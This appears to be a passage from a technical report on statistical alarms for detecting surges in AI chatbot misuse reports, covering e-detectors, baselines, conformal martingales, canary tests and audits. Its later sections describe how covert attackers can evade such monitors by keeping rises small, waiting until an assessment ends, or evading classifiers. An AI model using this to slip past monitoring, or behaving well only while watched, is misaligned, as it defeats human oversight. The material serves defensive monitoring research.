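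Other fields use the same idea. *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart that worked poorly because successive measurements were correlated, so the researchers fitted a forecasting model and ran the chart on the forecast errors. *Multiple change-point detection for Poisson point processes* (2023) uses an exact version for Hawkes processes, which replaces ordinary time with a clock that advances by the expected number of reports under the model. If the Hawkes model is correctly specified, reports on that clock form a Poisson process with a constant rate.

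In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) tested forecast-based bets on simulated counts. Each count was Poisson with a mean equal to a constant plus 0.3 times the previous count. They ran up to 500 such streams at once. When nothing changed, at time 200 their detectors were reporting a change in at most one of 1,500 runs. The detectors used the exact forecasting formula, which a real operator wouldn't know.

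Even correct forecasts delay alarms, because they adapt to the surge. Take a baseline forecast of 14 + 0.3 times the last count, which averages 20. A surge raises the 14 to 21, and the counts settle around 30. After an hour with 30 reports, the null hypothesis already predicts 23, so only the difference between 23 and 30 is evidence of a surge. The likelihood ratio then takes roughly 7 hours to raise an alarm instead of 3. With a coefficient of 0.5 on the last count, it takes 15 hours, and with 0.8, about four days.

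The last case resembles the Hawkes process with α = 0.8, in which a surge raises spontaneous reports from four an hour to six. Detection can take as little as 16 hours if triggered reports follow within minutes, because the spontaneous ones then stand out, but it takes several days if triggered reports are spread over many hours. An operator whose log shows which reports were spontaneous could stay close to 16 hours in either case, so recording the links between reports may shorten detection by days.

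Wang and colleagues built a CUSUM detector for Hawkes processes and compared it with a simple chart that counts events in a sliding window. Their detector found changes faster at the same average run length. It still did better than two standard alternatives when it was set for a change twice or half as large as the real one. But it could fail badly when it was set to detect changes in the wrong part of the network.

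The table gives the rough delay at b = 1,000. The first three rows are for campaigns of five reports each, when the rate rises from four campaigns an hour to six. The last row is for the forecasts above.

| Repair | What it still assumes | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Count each campaign once | Correct grouping; new campaigns are Poisson with mean at most 4, given the past | 16 hours |
| Cap each campaign at five reports and take the fifth root | Correct grouping; campaigns start independently; capped reports average at most 20, given the past | 16 hours |
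| Linear bet on reports, λ near 1 | Reports average at most 20, given the past | 23 hours |
| Likelihood ratio against a forecast | Given the past, the count is Poisson with at most the forecast mean | 7 hours to 4 days, depending on how strongly one hour affects the next |

### Which bursts are ordinary

A natural objection is that bursts are what the operator wants to detect. If one new prompt produces hundreds of reports in an afternoon, a method that counts them as a single campaign seems to discard the signal.

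An alarm is false only relative to a null hypothesis. If the null is that reports are independent and Poisson, one bored user who pastes the same prompt 45 times in an hour violates it, and the alarm is statistically correct. But that alarm is useless to a team that sees several such users a week. Before choosing a bet, the operator has to decide which bursts count as ordinary and write a null that allows them.

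The alternating spells show how much detection depends on what the operator counts as normal. If busy spells at 30 an hour count as normal and have a one in 12 chance of ending each hour, a lasting surge to 30 differs from normal traffic only in that it doesn't end. Each further busy hour adds ln(12/11), or 0.087, to the log evidence, so the evidence takes about 80 hours to reach 1,000. If the operator instead allows spells of any length at up to 30 an hour, this surge is part of the null and no valid alarm can detect it reliably.

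Epidemiologists face the same decision when they estimate normal levels from past data that include outbreaks. The system for England and Wales gives less weight to unusually high past counts, so that old outbreaks don't hide new ones. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) compares the original algorithm with two newer versions. An earlier simulation study had attributed the original's many false alarms mainly to giving high past counts too little weight and using too few past weeks.

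To get realistic test data, Enki and colleagues split real weekly counts into a baseline and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back. The original algorithm raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. The newer versions raised them in 0.76% and 0.87% of weeks and detected 51% and 53%. So treating more of the past bursts as ordinary seems to have roughly halved the false alarms and missed a few more outbreaks, although the newer versions differed in other ways too. (Some diseases are dangerous enough that every case gets an investigation, whatever the count, much like expert reports of a jailbreak.)

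An operator who cares about both the number of campaigns and their size can run two alarms. One counts new campaigns. The other sounds when a single campaign exceeds a size that, given the past, normal traffic reaches with probability at most one in 2,000 in any hour. If each alarm has a threshold of 2,000, the average run length of the pair is at least 1,000 hours, because the average of their scores is also an e-detector and is at least 1,000 whenever either score reaches 2,000. Using a threshold of 2,000 instead of 1,000 raises the log wealth needed by ln 2, or 0.69, which delays the campaign-count alarm by about an hour and a half. The new prompt with hundreds of reports sets off the second alarm, probably within the hour.

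### Many categories at once

Operators usually sort reports into categories, such as malware, fraud and sexual content, and one campaign can raise the counts in several categories at once. Public health agencies monitor a similar or larger number of counts. Enki and colleagues had data on more than 2,000 types of infectious organism, and *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes daily Covid-19 alerts for 316 local authorities in England.

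To combine categories, the operator can average their scores, even if the categories depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Multiplying the scores is much riskier because it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two classifiers flag exactly the same conversations. If normal reports are Poisson with mean 20, each classifier's likelihood-ratio increment L has mean 1, but the product of the two is L², which has mean e^5, or about 148.

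Multiplying the categories' scores is valid if the categories are independent given the past, and it is then faster than averaging. Two independent categories that both rise from 20 reports an hour to 30 add 4.3 to log wealth each hour, compared with 2.16 for one alone. Averaging never gains this speed, but the delay it adds is limited. With 50 categories, one rising score has to reach 50,000 to bring the average to 1,000 by itself. That extra factor of 50 is 3.9 in log wealth, which the likelihood ratio gains in about two hours and the linear bet in about ten, if each category has its own baseline of 20 an hour.

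Even averages can lose their guarantee when one stream helps to predict another. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an example in which one stream reveals the next value of a second. A bet on the second stream may then be unfair to someone who sees both streams, even if it is fair to someone who sees only the second. This could easily happen with misuse reports. If classifiers flag conversations at once and users complain a day later, today's flags help to predict tomorrow's complaints. An operator who reads both logs therefore needs bets whose expected increment is at most 1 given everything in both.

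An operator monitoring many categories also wants to know which ones changed. Statisticians often measure errors in this task by the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. But even if nothing has changed, any detector with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm, and every change it reports is then false. In that case, the false discovery rate at the first alarm is 100%, however long the alarm took.

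Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time and call the result error over patience. If it is at most 0.0001, an analyst whose watches last 100 hours on average has a false discovery rate of at most 1%, whatever rule decides when each watch ends. They give two procedures for K categories, each with its own e-detector:

- e-d-Bonferroni reports every category whose score is at least K/β. It limits the expected number of false reports to β times the expected monitoring time.
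- e-d-BH reports the r highest-scoring categories, for the largest r at which the r-th highest score is at least K/(α · r). It limits the false discovery rate to α times the expected monitoring time.

With 50 categories and α = β = 1/1,000, a category rising alone must reach a score of 50,000 under either procedure. If ten categories rise together, each must reach only 5,000 under e-d-BH. A jailbreak that works for many kinds of misuse is therefore easier to detect than one that affects a single category.

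In one simulation, half of 100 independent streams shifted by half a standard deviation. On average, e-d-BH needed 77 observations to identify 80% of the changed streams at once, and e-d-Bonferroni needed 112. Separate detectors with no correction for the number of streams needed 68, but when nothing changed, they raised a false alarm within 400 observations in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for the two corrected procedures.

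An operator who only wants to know whether something has changed can average all the scores and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1,000. This alarm never comes later than e-d-Bonferroni at the same level, and it often comes sooner because several moderately high scores can trigger it together. Reviewers can then start reading conversations before e-d-BH has enough evidence to identify the categories.

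## A baseline that moves: daily cycles, growth and product changes

More people use a chatbot by day than at night, so more conversations get flagged by day even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose the normal rate is 10 reports an hour for the 12 hours of night and 30 for the 12 hours of day. If the detector's baseline is fixed at the average of 20, every morning looks like the start of a surge. The likelihood-ratio alarm sounds after about four hours, as in the busy spells described earlier.

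The linear bet with λ near 1 takes about 14 hours to reach a score of 1,000, and night usually falls before then. It raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in ten, but would do so on most days if the busy period lasted 16 hours.

A fixed baseline also hides surges at night. If misuse rises by half at 3 a.m., reports go from 10 to 15 an hour, but both bets keep losing money because 15 is still below the baseline of 20.

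Growth causes the same problem more slowly. If traffic grows by 2% a week, a baseline of 20 becomes 22 after five weeks. The likelihood ratio's expected increment is then e^(22 · 0.5 − 10) = e, or about 2.7, while the linear bet's is 22/20 = 1.1 at λ = 1. The linear bet gives false alarms sooner, even though its expected increment is smaller. With CUSUM, the likelihood ratio's average run length drops from about 5,200 hours (217 days) to roughly 12 days, and the linear bet's drops from several years to about four days. The linear bet with λ = 1 is in effect a bet on 21 reports an hour, so it grows in a typical hour when the rate is 22. The likelihood ratio bets on 30, so it still shrinks in a typical hour at that rate and needs a run of unusually high counts to reach the threshold.

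### Leaving room for error in the baseline

Even a constant baseline has to be estimated from past logs. A normal week brings about 3,360 reports in 168 hours, so the estimated average has a standard error of √3,360/168, or 0.35 an hour. An upper limit with a 0.1% chance of being too low is about 21.1 an hour. If the operator uses 21.1 instead of 20, the likelihood ratio takes roughly 4.2 hours to detect a surge to 30, up from 3.2, and the linear bet takes roughly 21 hours, up from 18. With weighted stakes, the chance of ever having a false alarm is then at most 0.2%, with 0.1% from the alarm itself and 0.1% from the chance that the limit is too low.

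That limit is valid only if the operator decides in advance to calculate it after one week. An operator who recalculates it every hour, and starts monitoring once it looks tight enough, needs a limit that holds at all times. Lindon and Kallus derive one from their gamma mixture. Their upper limit is the largest expected total against which the mixture's wealth is still below 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of error. With φ = 10 and α = 0.1%, the upper limit after the same week is about 21.6 an hour, and the delay is about five hours. The limit also holds if the rate varies during the week, but it then covers only the week's average, which is a poor baseline for a particular hour such as 3 p.m.

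A separate baseline for each hour of the week would follow the daily cycle. However, ten weeks of logs contain only ten counts for each hour, and if those counts average 20, the upper limit on that hour's baseline is nearly 25. With a baseline of 25, even the best bet on a surge to 30 takes about 15 hours to raise an alarm. These baselines also fail on public holidays and whenever a product launch brings in new users.

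### Letting the traffic cancel

The main repair is to compare flagged conversations with all the others. Lindon and Malek consider several kinds of events whose rates rise and fall together. Suppose events of kind i follow a Poisson process with rate w_i · v(t), where v(t) is the traffic at time t and w_i is a constant. Whatever the traffic does, the probability that the next event is of kind i is

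w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + …).

The traffic v(t) appears in every rate, so it cancels, and the operator never has to estimate it.

If a service has 20,000 conversations an hour and 20 of them are flagged, the next conversation has a 0.001 chance of being flagged under the null. A bet on a rise to 0.0015 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.0015/0.001 = 1.5 after each flagged conversation and by 0.9985/0.999, or about 0.9995, after each unflagged one. The table compares the hourly change in log wealth under this bet with the change under the earlier bet on the count alone.

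| Situation | Conversations | Flagged | Bet on the count | Bet on the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 20,000 | 20 | −1.89 | −1.89 |
| Normal hour at night | 10,000 | 10 | −5.95 | −0.95 |
| Launch that doubles traffic | 40,000 | 40 | +6.22 | −3.79 |
| Surge | 20,000 | 30 | +2.16 | +2.17 |
| Surge at night | 10,000 | 15 | −3.92 | +1.08 |

The bet on the share loses money in all three harmless cases and makes money in both surges. During a surge, its wealth reaches 1,000 after about 64,000 conversations, which takes 3.2 hours at normal traffic and 6.4 hours at night.

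This bet also assumes less than the likelihood ratio for hourly counts, because it doesn't require a Poisson model of the traffic. A single conversation has only two possible outcomes, so the bet is valid whenever the chance of a flag, given everything so far, is at most one in 1,000. Clustered reports still break this condition, because a copied prompt makes the next conversation more likely to be flagged.

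Lindon and Malek average over all possible shares, with most of the weight near the null, so they don't have to fix the size of the surge in advance. If that weight is equivalent to 10,000 earlier conversations, the result is almost the same as the gamma mixture with φ = 10, and the alarm sounds in the fifth hour of the surge.

### When the share itself drifts

The flagged share can change when the mix of users changes, even if users behave as before. Suppose half of weekday conversations come from businesses, with a flagged share of 0.0005, and half from consumers, with a share of 0.0015. On Saturday, consumers account for 80% of the traffic, so the overall share rises from 0.001 to 0.0013. If traffic stays at 20,000 conversations an hour, the bet gains 0.54 an hour in log wealth and raises a false alarm on Saturday afternoon. An operator that can tell the groups apart can avoid this by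 keeping a separate score for each and averaging the scores, as for categories of misuse.

Late reports cause another mismatch. Suppose, as before, that half the reports come from users who complain a day later. If traffic doubles for one day and then returns to normal, the next day the operator receives 10 reports an hour from classifiers and 20 from users complaining about the busy day. That makes 30 reports for 20,000 conversations, the same as in the surge. The operator can avoid this by comparing complaints with the previous day's traffic.

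Lindon and Malek found a drifting share in real data from a streaming company that was comparing two versions of its sign-up pages. They first assumed that each version had a constant sign-up rate. Soon, however, no single value lay inside all of their anytime-valid intervals for that rate, which would have been very unlikely if the rates had been constant. The ratio between the two versions' rates looked stable, and was enough to pick a winner in about one week instead of nine.

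They compare this to an example from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which two guns fire at the same target at the same moments in gusty wind. The wind changes each gun's chance of hitting but affects both equally. Companies can get the same protection by randomly assigning users to two versions of a product, though this is useful mainly for planned changes.

### Testing whether the order matters

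Conformal test martingales need no baseline at all. They test exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. Vovk and colleagues build them in three steps:

1. Give each observation a score. For hourly reports, the score could simply be the count.
2. Rank the newest score among all scores so far. The conformal p-value is the fraction of scores below it, plus a random part of the ties. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
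3. Bet on the next p-value with the increment 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on high ranks, −1 for a bet on low ranks and 0 for no bet. The average of p is 0.5 under the null, so the increment has mean 1.

Their betting rule, the Simple Jumper, splits the money equally among the three values of ε. Before each observation, it pools 1% of the money and redistributes it equally so that no bet runs out of money.

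Because the martingale tests only the order of the data, it also reacts to harmless changes. A daily cycle isn't exchangeable, since busy hours tend to follow busy hours, and neither is steady growth. In the wine experiment, the fastest alarm came from a score that ignored the quality ratings and measured only how unusual each wine's chemistry was. It raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines, compared with 55 to 720 for scores based on prediction errors. But the chemistry score would also react to new kinds of wine that the program still rates correctly, when no retraining is needed.

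The choice of score therefore determines which changes the martingale can detect. But even a well-chosen score can stop detecting a change, because each new observation joins the record that later ones are ranked against. In some of Vovk and colleagues' runs, the martingale stopped growing once the record held enough red wines that new ones no longer looked unusual. A long surge in misuse could stop looking unusual in the same way.

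### WATCH: adapting to harmless changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights past observations so that the ranking allows for a change in inputs. It monitors a model that predicts an outcome from inputs, such as a patient's risk of sepsis from age and vital signs. If younger patients start to arrive, past observations from young patients get more weight. A second conformal martingale tracks only the inputs and starts the reweighting when it detects a shift. A classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones then supplies the weights.

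Using both martingales also helps identify the cause of an alarm. If only the main one raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct.

In an experiment with US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 observations and averaged the results over 200 runs. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. They also tested an image classifier with artificially brightened pictures. When the brightening was mild and more than half the pictures were untouched, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm, while WATCH raised none. WATCH also raised an alarm when the brightening was strongest and only 30% of the pictures were untouched.

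This tolerance barely slowed detection when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. On three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change, and the standard martingale took 115, 192 and 170. An older method that tracks the predictor's errors directly took between 475 and 813, with a 1% limit on the false-alarm probability in each case. WATCH's advantage over the older method was smaller for alarms with a required average run length, where one version of the older method matched WATCH on one dataset and came within ten observations of it on another.

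WATCH's guarantee holds only if the weights are exactly right, but in practice they are estimates. The latest version of the paper also adds a condition that earlier versions omitted: a new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. A stream in which each report prompts the next could violate this condition.

For misuse reports, the outcome could be whether a conversation gets flagged, and the inputs could describe the conversation. The operator would have to choose those inputs carefully, because WATCH could adapt to a surge and raise no alarm. A wave of copied jailbreak prompts changes the inputs, but if the classifier flags these prompts as reliably as before, the relation between inputs and flags stays the same. Inputs such as language, country and product seem safer than the text of the prompt, because they describe the mix of users without describing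 the attack. Prinster and colleagues didn't test WATCH on language models and list this as future work.

### Learning a constant baseline

A detector can learn a constant but unknown baseline from the stream. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (September 2026), Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that existing conformal methods, which take this approach, can be very slow to detect a change. In one of their examples, two gamblers share a stake. One bets on high ranks and the other, more cautiously, on low ranks. Both lose money before the change, but the first loses faster and holds almost none of the remaining money when the ranks rise.

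The usual conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts don't solve this. They divide the pair's total wealth by its value at an earlier time, which doesn't change how unevenly that wealth is split. The detection delay can then grow with the square root of the required average run length instead of its logarithm. For a run length of a million observations, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14.

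Bhattacharyya and Ramdas start a new pair with equal stakes at every observation and also learn the score from the data. For long run lengths and late changes, the delay approaches the logarithm of the run length, divided by the KL divergence, which is the same limit as for an operator who knows both distributions. In a simulation with a fixed score and a limit on the false-alarm probability, a conformal martingale that never restarts had a median delay about 350 times as long as their restarted version for the latest change they tried. The theory assumes independent observations and very long logs, so it gives little guidance on the delay at b = 1,000.

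In July 2026, Saha and Ramdas proposed a different detector, which keeps a Shiryaev–Roberts total for every possible baseline and raises the alarm when the smallest total reaches the threshold. The alarm therefore sounds only when no constant baseline can explain the whole log. In simulations with a required average run length of 1,000, the mean rose by one standard deviation after 500 observations. Saha and Ramdas's method took 17.3 observations on average to detect the rise. An older method took 28.5, and the theoretical benchmark was 13.8.

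The detection delay depends on how much normal traffic came first. After a normal week at 20 reports an hour, baselines up to about 21.3 are still plausible, so the detector has to distinguish a surge to 30 from a baseline of 21.3, which takes at least about 4.4 hours. After only one normal day, baselines up to about 23.6 are plausible, and the delay is closer to nine hours. These estimates assume the detector keeps the evidence from the normal period, which one version of Saha and Ramdas's method does with a small penalty.

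A surge that starts almost at once may be impossible to detect. Saha and Ramdas prove that if a detector must accept any constant baseline and has a false-alarm probability of at most α, the chance that it ever detects a change after T observations is at most

(T · D + ln 2) / ln(1/α),

where D is the KL divergence of the normal distribution from the surge. For Poisson rates of 20 and 30, D is 1.89. With α = 1/1,000 and one normal hour before the surge, the chance is at most 37%. With two normal hours, it is at most 65%. No amount of later data helps, because a stream that has almost always brought 30 reports an hour looks like one with a baseline of 30.

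Both approaches would treat a daily cycle as a change, so operators should apply them to shares or forecast errors, not to raw hourly counts.

### Planned changes

Operators know in advance when they will release a new model, install a new filter or change their usage policy. The simplest response is to reset the alarm on that date, which can mean setting the score to zero or changing the baseline. Setting the score to zero never causes extra false alarms, because it can only lower the score. At worst, it discards a few hours of evidence about a surge in progress. Changing the baseline is riskier, because a baseline that is too low causes false alarms and one that is too high makes the alarm miss surges.

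A new filter is the easiest case, because the operator can run the old and new filters on the same conversations. The old filter's flags continue to feed the existing alarm, even if the company no longer acts on them, until the new filter has produced enough flags to set a baseline. The operator can also run the new filter on stored conversations before the launch, if privacy rules allow it. When a policy changes, reviewers can similarly label a sample of reports under both the old and new rules for a few weeks.

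For a new model, the two versions have to serve different users. In what software companies call a canary test, a small, randomly chosen group gets the new version and a comparison group stays on a copy of the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs these tests. Its earlier system used ordinary statistical tests, which developers ran repeatedly to catch problems early. The new tests are anytime-valid and compare whole distributions instead of averages. An update could leave the average waiting time before a film starts unchanged but make the longest waits longer. Similarly, a new AI model might have the same average harm score as the old one but more conversations with very high scores.

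Lindon and colleagues also added a rule for stopping when nothing is wrong. Without it, a test of two identical versions would usually run forever. The rule ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter, and it lets developers calculate the maximum sample size in advance.

Lindon and Kallus extended the comparison of two groups to counts of events in continuous time. They applied it to an Android update that was meant to speed up playback but made it crash. Support calls about streaming rose sharply in the group with the update, and the test detected the difference almost immediately. Their method also bounds the difference in expected calls between the two groups, which an AI company could use to estimate how many extra misuse reports a new model is causing.

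The number of users who should get the new model depends on whether it matters more to detect a rise in misuse quickly or to limit how many people are exposed to the model. Suppose the old model produces 20 flagged reports an hour when it serves all users, and the new one produces 50% more per user.

| Share of users on the new model | Rough time to reach 1,000 | Extra reports in that time |
|---|---|---|
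| 10% | 36 hours | 36 |
| 50% | 14 hours | 69 |

The smaller group takes more than twice as long to produce an alarm but causes about half as many extra reports. An operator who already knew that half the users normally produce 10 reports an hour could detect the rise in that half in 6.4 hours, so using a comparison group roughly doubles the delay. In exchange, the comparison group protects against changes in traffic and in the mix of users, which the operator can't predict well at a launch.

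However, the comparison detects only differences between the two versions. If a new jailbreak works equally well on both, reports rise in both groups and the test does not detect the increase. The alarm on the overall share of flagged conversations must therefore keep running during the test, preferably on the group that still uses the old model, where the old baseline still applies.

Sometimes an operator can't keep the old version running, for instance when it has to replace a filter overnight to block a serious jailbreak. It then has to reset the baseline. The first days are the most dangerous because people start looking for ways around a new model or filter as soon as it appears. If the operator learns the new baseline from those days alone, a surge that begins in the first hour becomes part of it. It is safer to use a provisional baseline from tests before the launch, with an upper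 limit for error, and have reviewers read a random sample of flagged conversations every day until the log contains at least one normal week.

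## Attackers who respond to detection

People who misuse a model may know that the operator counts reports, and may change their behaviour in response. Shin and colleagues consider an adversary who watches the data, decides each hour whether the surge starts, and chooses what comes next based on everything so far. Their limit on false alarms, a guarantee on the average run length, still holds because it only applies to traffic in which no surge ever starts.

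The limit on detection delay is more fragile because it assumes that once a surge starts, the counts follow one fixed distribution, whatever happened before. The limit covers a surge that starts at the worst possible moment, but it no longer applies if attackers slow down when they suspect they have been noticed. If they keep the rise small from the outset, the limit still applies but becomes very long. If they change which conversations get flagged, an alarm that counts flags may miss the surge.

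### How much a small rise lets through

A rise from 20 reports an hour to 30 provides 2.16 units of log evidence an hour, so it takes about 3.2 hours to reach b = 1,000 and lets through about 32 extra reports. A rise from 20 to 21 provides only

21 · ln(21/20) − 1 ≈ 0.025

an hour. Reaching 1,000 then takes roughly 280 hours, and about 280 extra reports get through. The smaller surge does nearly nine times as much damage before the alarm, if damage means extra reports.

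Halving a small rise in reports about doubles the total number of extra reports before the alarm, because the evidence gained each hour grows with the square of the rise. For a small rise of d reports an hour, the KL divergence is about d²/40, so the delay is about 276/d² hours and the total is about 276/d extra reports.

These figures assume that the operator bets on a rise of the right size. If the rate is 22, a CUSUM score designed for a rate of 30 takes about 12 days to raise an alarm, and around 580 extra reports arrive in that time. With the gamma mixture described earlier, which spreads the bet over many rates, the alarm takes about 4 days and 200 extra reports arrive.

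The formula 276/d suggests that tiny rises could do unlimited damage, but false alarms prevent this. An alarm with an average run length of 1,000 hours goes off about every 1,000 hours anyway, and reviewers then look at the traffic. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work out what this implies for an adversary who knows the run length. They use the exact formulas for CUSUM when the data form a continuous random walk:

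average run length = (2/μ²) · (e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²) · (e^(−h) + h − 1)

Here h is the logarithm of the threshold, and μ is the size of the rise measured in standard deviations, which is about d/√20 for hourly counts. If the operator sets h so that the run length is exactly 1,000 hours, the formulas give these results.

| Extra reports per hour | Average delay | Extra reports before the alarm |
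|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 hours | 73 |
| 1 | 97 hours | 97 |
| 0.47 | 233 hours | 109 |
| 0.1 | 655 hours | 66 |

The delay for one extra report an hour is 97 hours instead of 280 because the threshold is lower. At b = 1,000, CUSUM's actual run length is far longer than 1,000 hours, and this difference affects the delay most when the rise is small. The total peaks at about 109 extra reports. For rises smaller than the one that produces this peak, the delay approaches 1,000 hours, but they are too small to do much harm in that time.

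The peak grows with the square root of the run length. Quadrupling the run length to 4,000 hours delays the alarm for a surge to 30 by only about 40 minutes, but doubles the worst-case total to around 217 extra reports. A long run length therefore has little effect on how quickly the alarm detects a surge of fixed size, but allows many more extra reports when attackers adjust to it.

The same three researchers, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), extend this to separate observations, such as hourly counts, in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They prove that if the surge gets closer to normal traffic at the right rate as the run length grows, even the best possible delay grows in proportion to the run length rather than to its logarithm. They also show that if the damage per observation is the KL divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, the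 largest total damage grows like the run length to the power 1 − ρ. When damage is proportional to the size of the rise, ρ is ½, so the largest total again grows like the square root of the run length.

Both papers assume independent observations with one distribution before the change and another after it. Clustered reports and attackers who vary their pace don't fit that assumption. The results also assume the operator knows the size of the rise, which a real operator doesn't, so 109 extra reports is an optimistic figure for the worst case.

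None of this counts what it costs to run an operation. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, study a game in which an agent earns a reward for every step until a monitor detects it. When the monitor's false-alarm probability α is small, the agent's best total is approximately

ln(1/α) · (largest possible reward per unit of KL divergence).

Harris and colleagues assume that prompts arrive independently and that the agent loses money if it behaves normally. The second assumption matters a lot here. Suppose an operation's running costs equal the value of the misuse behind two reports an hour. A rise of less than two reports an hour then loses money, and the most profitable rise is about four an hour, which a matching bet detects in about 18 hours. So identity checks, or anything else that makes accounts expensive to maintain, may push attackers towards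 surges that are easier to detect.

### A limit that holds for any attacker

An operator can limit the total damage without predicting how attackers will behave. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an AI agent that carries out H tasks, each of which may end in a violation. The monitor averages the likelihood ratios for H evenly spaced violation rates above a reference rate p₀, and permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 1/α.

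If the monitor hasn't stopped the agent, every likelihood ratio in that average must still be below H/α. One of them belongs to a rate very close to the one actually observed, and its logarithm is roughly the number of tasks times the KL divergence between the observed rate and p₀. The observed rate therefore can't be far above p₀. Singh's exact result is that the number of violations can exceed p₀ times the number of tasks by at most

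√(½ · H · (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1.

This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so it doesn't require independence or a model of the attacker. A monitor that bets on one fixed rate has no such limit. Singh proves that its expected excess can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, even if the attacker never reacts.

The formula is nearly useless for rare events. With 20,000 conversations an hour and a flagged share of one in 1,000, it allows about 21,000 extra flags in a week, when the normal total is 3,360. The same reasoning gives a much tighter limit with the gamma mixture for hourly counts. With φ = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, a week can pass without an alarm only if it has fewer than about 261 reports above the expected 3,360. Over four weeks the limit is about 536. If the operator starts a new mixture every hour and adds up the scores, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts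 method, these limits apply to any week or four-week period, whenever it begins.

Singh also ran a live test with simulated banking tasks, in which the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could read its current score. Without a monitor, each series of 24 tasks averaged 12.00 violations. The mixture reduced this to 3.81, and a monitor that bet on one fixed rate reduced it to 4.71. Neither raised a false alarm in 48 series without an attack.

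Much of that reduction came from stopping the agent early. The mixture ended 45 of the 48 attacked series, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 24 to about 12. Violations per completed task fell less, from 0.50 to 0.31.

The alarm also has to keep running after an initial assessment. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two groups of agents. The attackers behaved normally until an assessment ended and then became active, while the controls remained inactive. All 48 agents passed the assessment. In the four tasks that followed, the attackers caused 96 violations in 192 attempts, while the controls caused none in 191. No test of the earlier data could have told the two groups apart, because they were behaving identically at the time. Similarly, an operator who watches a new model closely for two quiet weeks and then relaxes could miss attackers who waited.

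Misuse monitoring doesn't meet two of the conditions for Singh's limit. The first is that the monitor stops the system permanently, but a company that resets its alarm and carries on gives attackers a new allowance each time. The second is that outcomes are recorded correctly, which is much harder to ensure with flagged reports.

### When flags stop tracking misuse

Suppose 20 conversations an hour involve misuse, and the classifier catches 90% of them. It produces 18 correct flags and two false ones, for a total of 20. Misuse then doubles to 40 conversations an hour, but in a form the classifier catches only 45% of the time. With the same two false flags, the total is still 20.

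If acts of misuse follow a Poisson distribution and the classifier catches each one independently, the flags have the same Poisson distribution, with mean 20, before and after the attackers adapt. No test based on flags alone can distinguish the two streams, however much data it has. Alarms sound no more often than in normal times, while missed cases rise from two an hour to 22.

Classifiers get worse over time even when nobody is trying to fool them. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their 2023 data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it, so the rise came only from changes in which prompts were popular.

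If the detector catches 94.5% of jailbreaks instead of 99.8%, correct flags fall by only about 5%, which wouldn't hide a doubling of misuse. The example above needs a much sharper drop, such as one caused by a new technique that the classifier mostly misses. The average detection rate may not show such a drop, because the misses can be concentrated in the newest prompts, which are the most likely to be behind a surge.

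Retraining helps against gradual change. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own predictions, with no human labels after the first month. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. But a detector can't learn from prompts it labels as harmless, and they report that the method fails when an attack is completely new.

For new attacks they built a second system, which separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question attached to it, tries the jailbreak with other known harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. It was less accurate overall than the retrained detector, but it found some attacks that the detector had missed. At 20,000 conversations an hour, a 1% rate means about 200 false flags an hour, so the system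 is more suitable for finding examples to study than for counting reports.

### The price of random audits

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers read a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not. Attackers can't affect the result by getting past the classifier, because the sample doesn't depend on it.

In the example, misuse rises from 0.1% of conversations to 0.2%. A matching bet doubles the gambler's wealth whenever a reviewer finds misuse and multiplies it by 0.999 whenever a conversation is harmless. The average log growth after the rise is

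0.002 · ln 2 + 0.998 · ln(0.998/0.999) ≈ 0.00039

per conversation, so reaching 1,000 takes about 18,000 reviewed conversations. At one minute each, that is 300 hours of reading. A team that reads 100 conversations an hour around the clock would need about a week.

Nearly all of this effort goes into reading harmless conversations. Reviewers may already be checking the flagged conversations, so the operator could sample only the unflagged ones. Among those, the share with misuse rises from about 0.01% to 0.11%, and detecting the increase takes only about 4,200 reviews.

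However, the operator has to know the normal share of missed cases. Only about ten in 100,000 unflagged conversations are missed cases, so estimating the share accurately takes far more reading than the audit itself. If the operator knows only that the share is at most 0.05%, the number of reviews rises to about 26,000, which is more than sampling everything would require.

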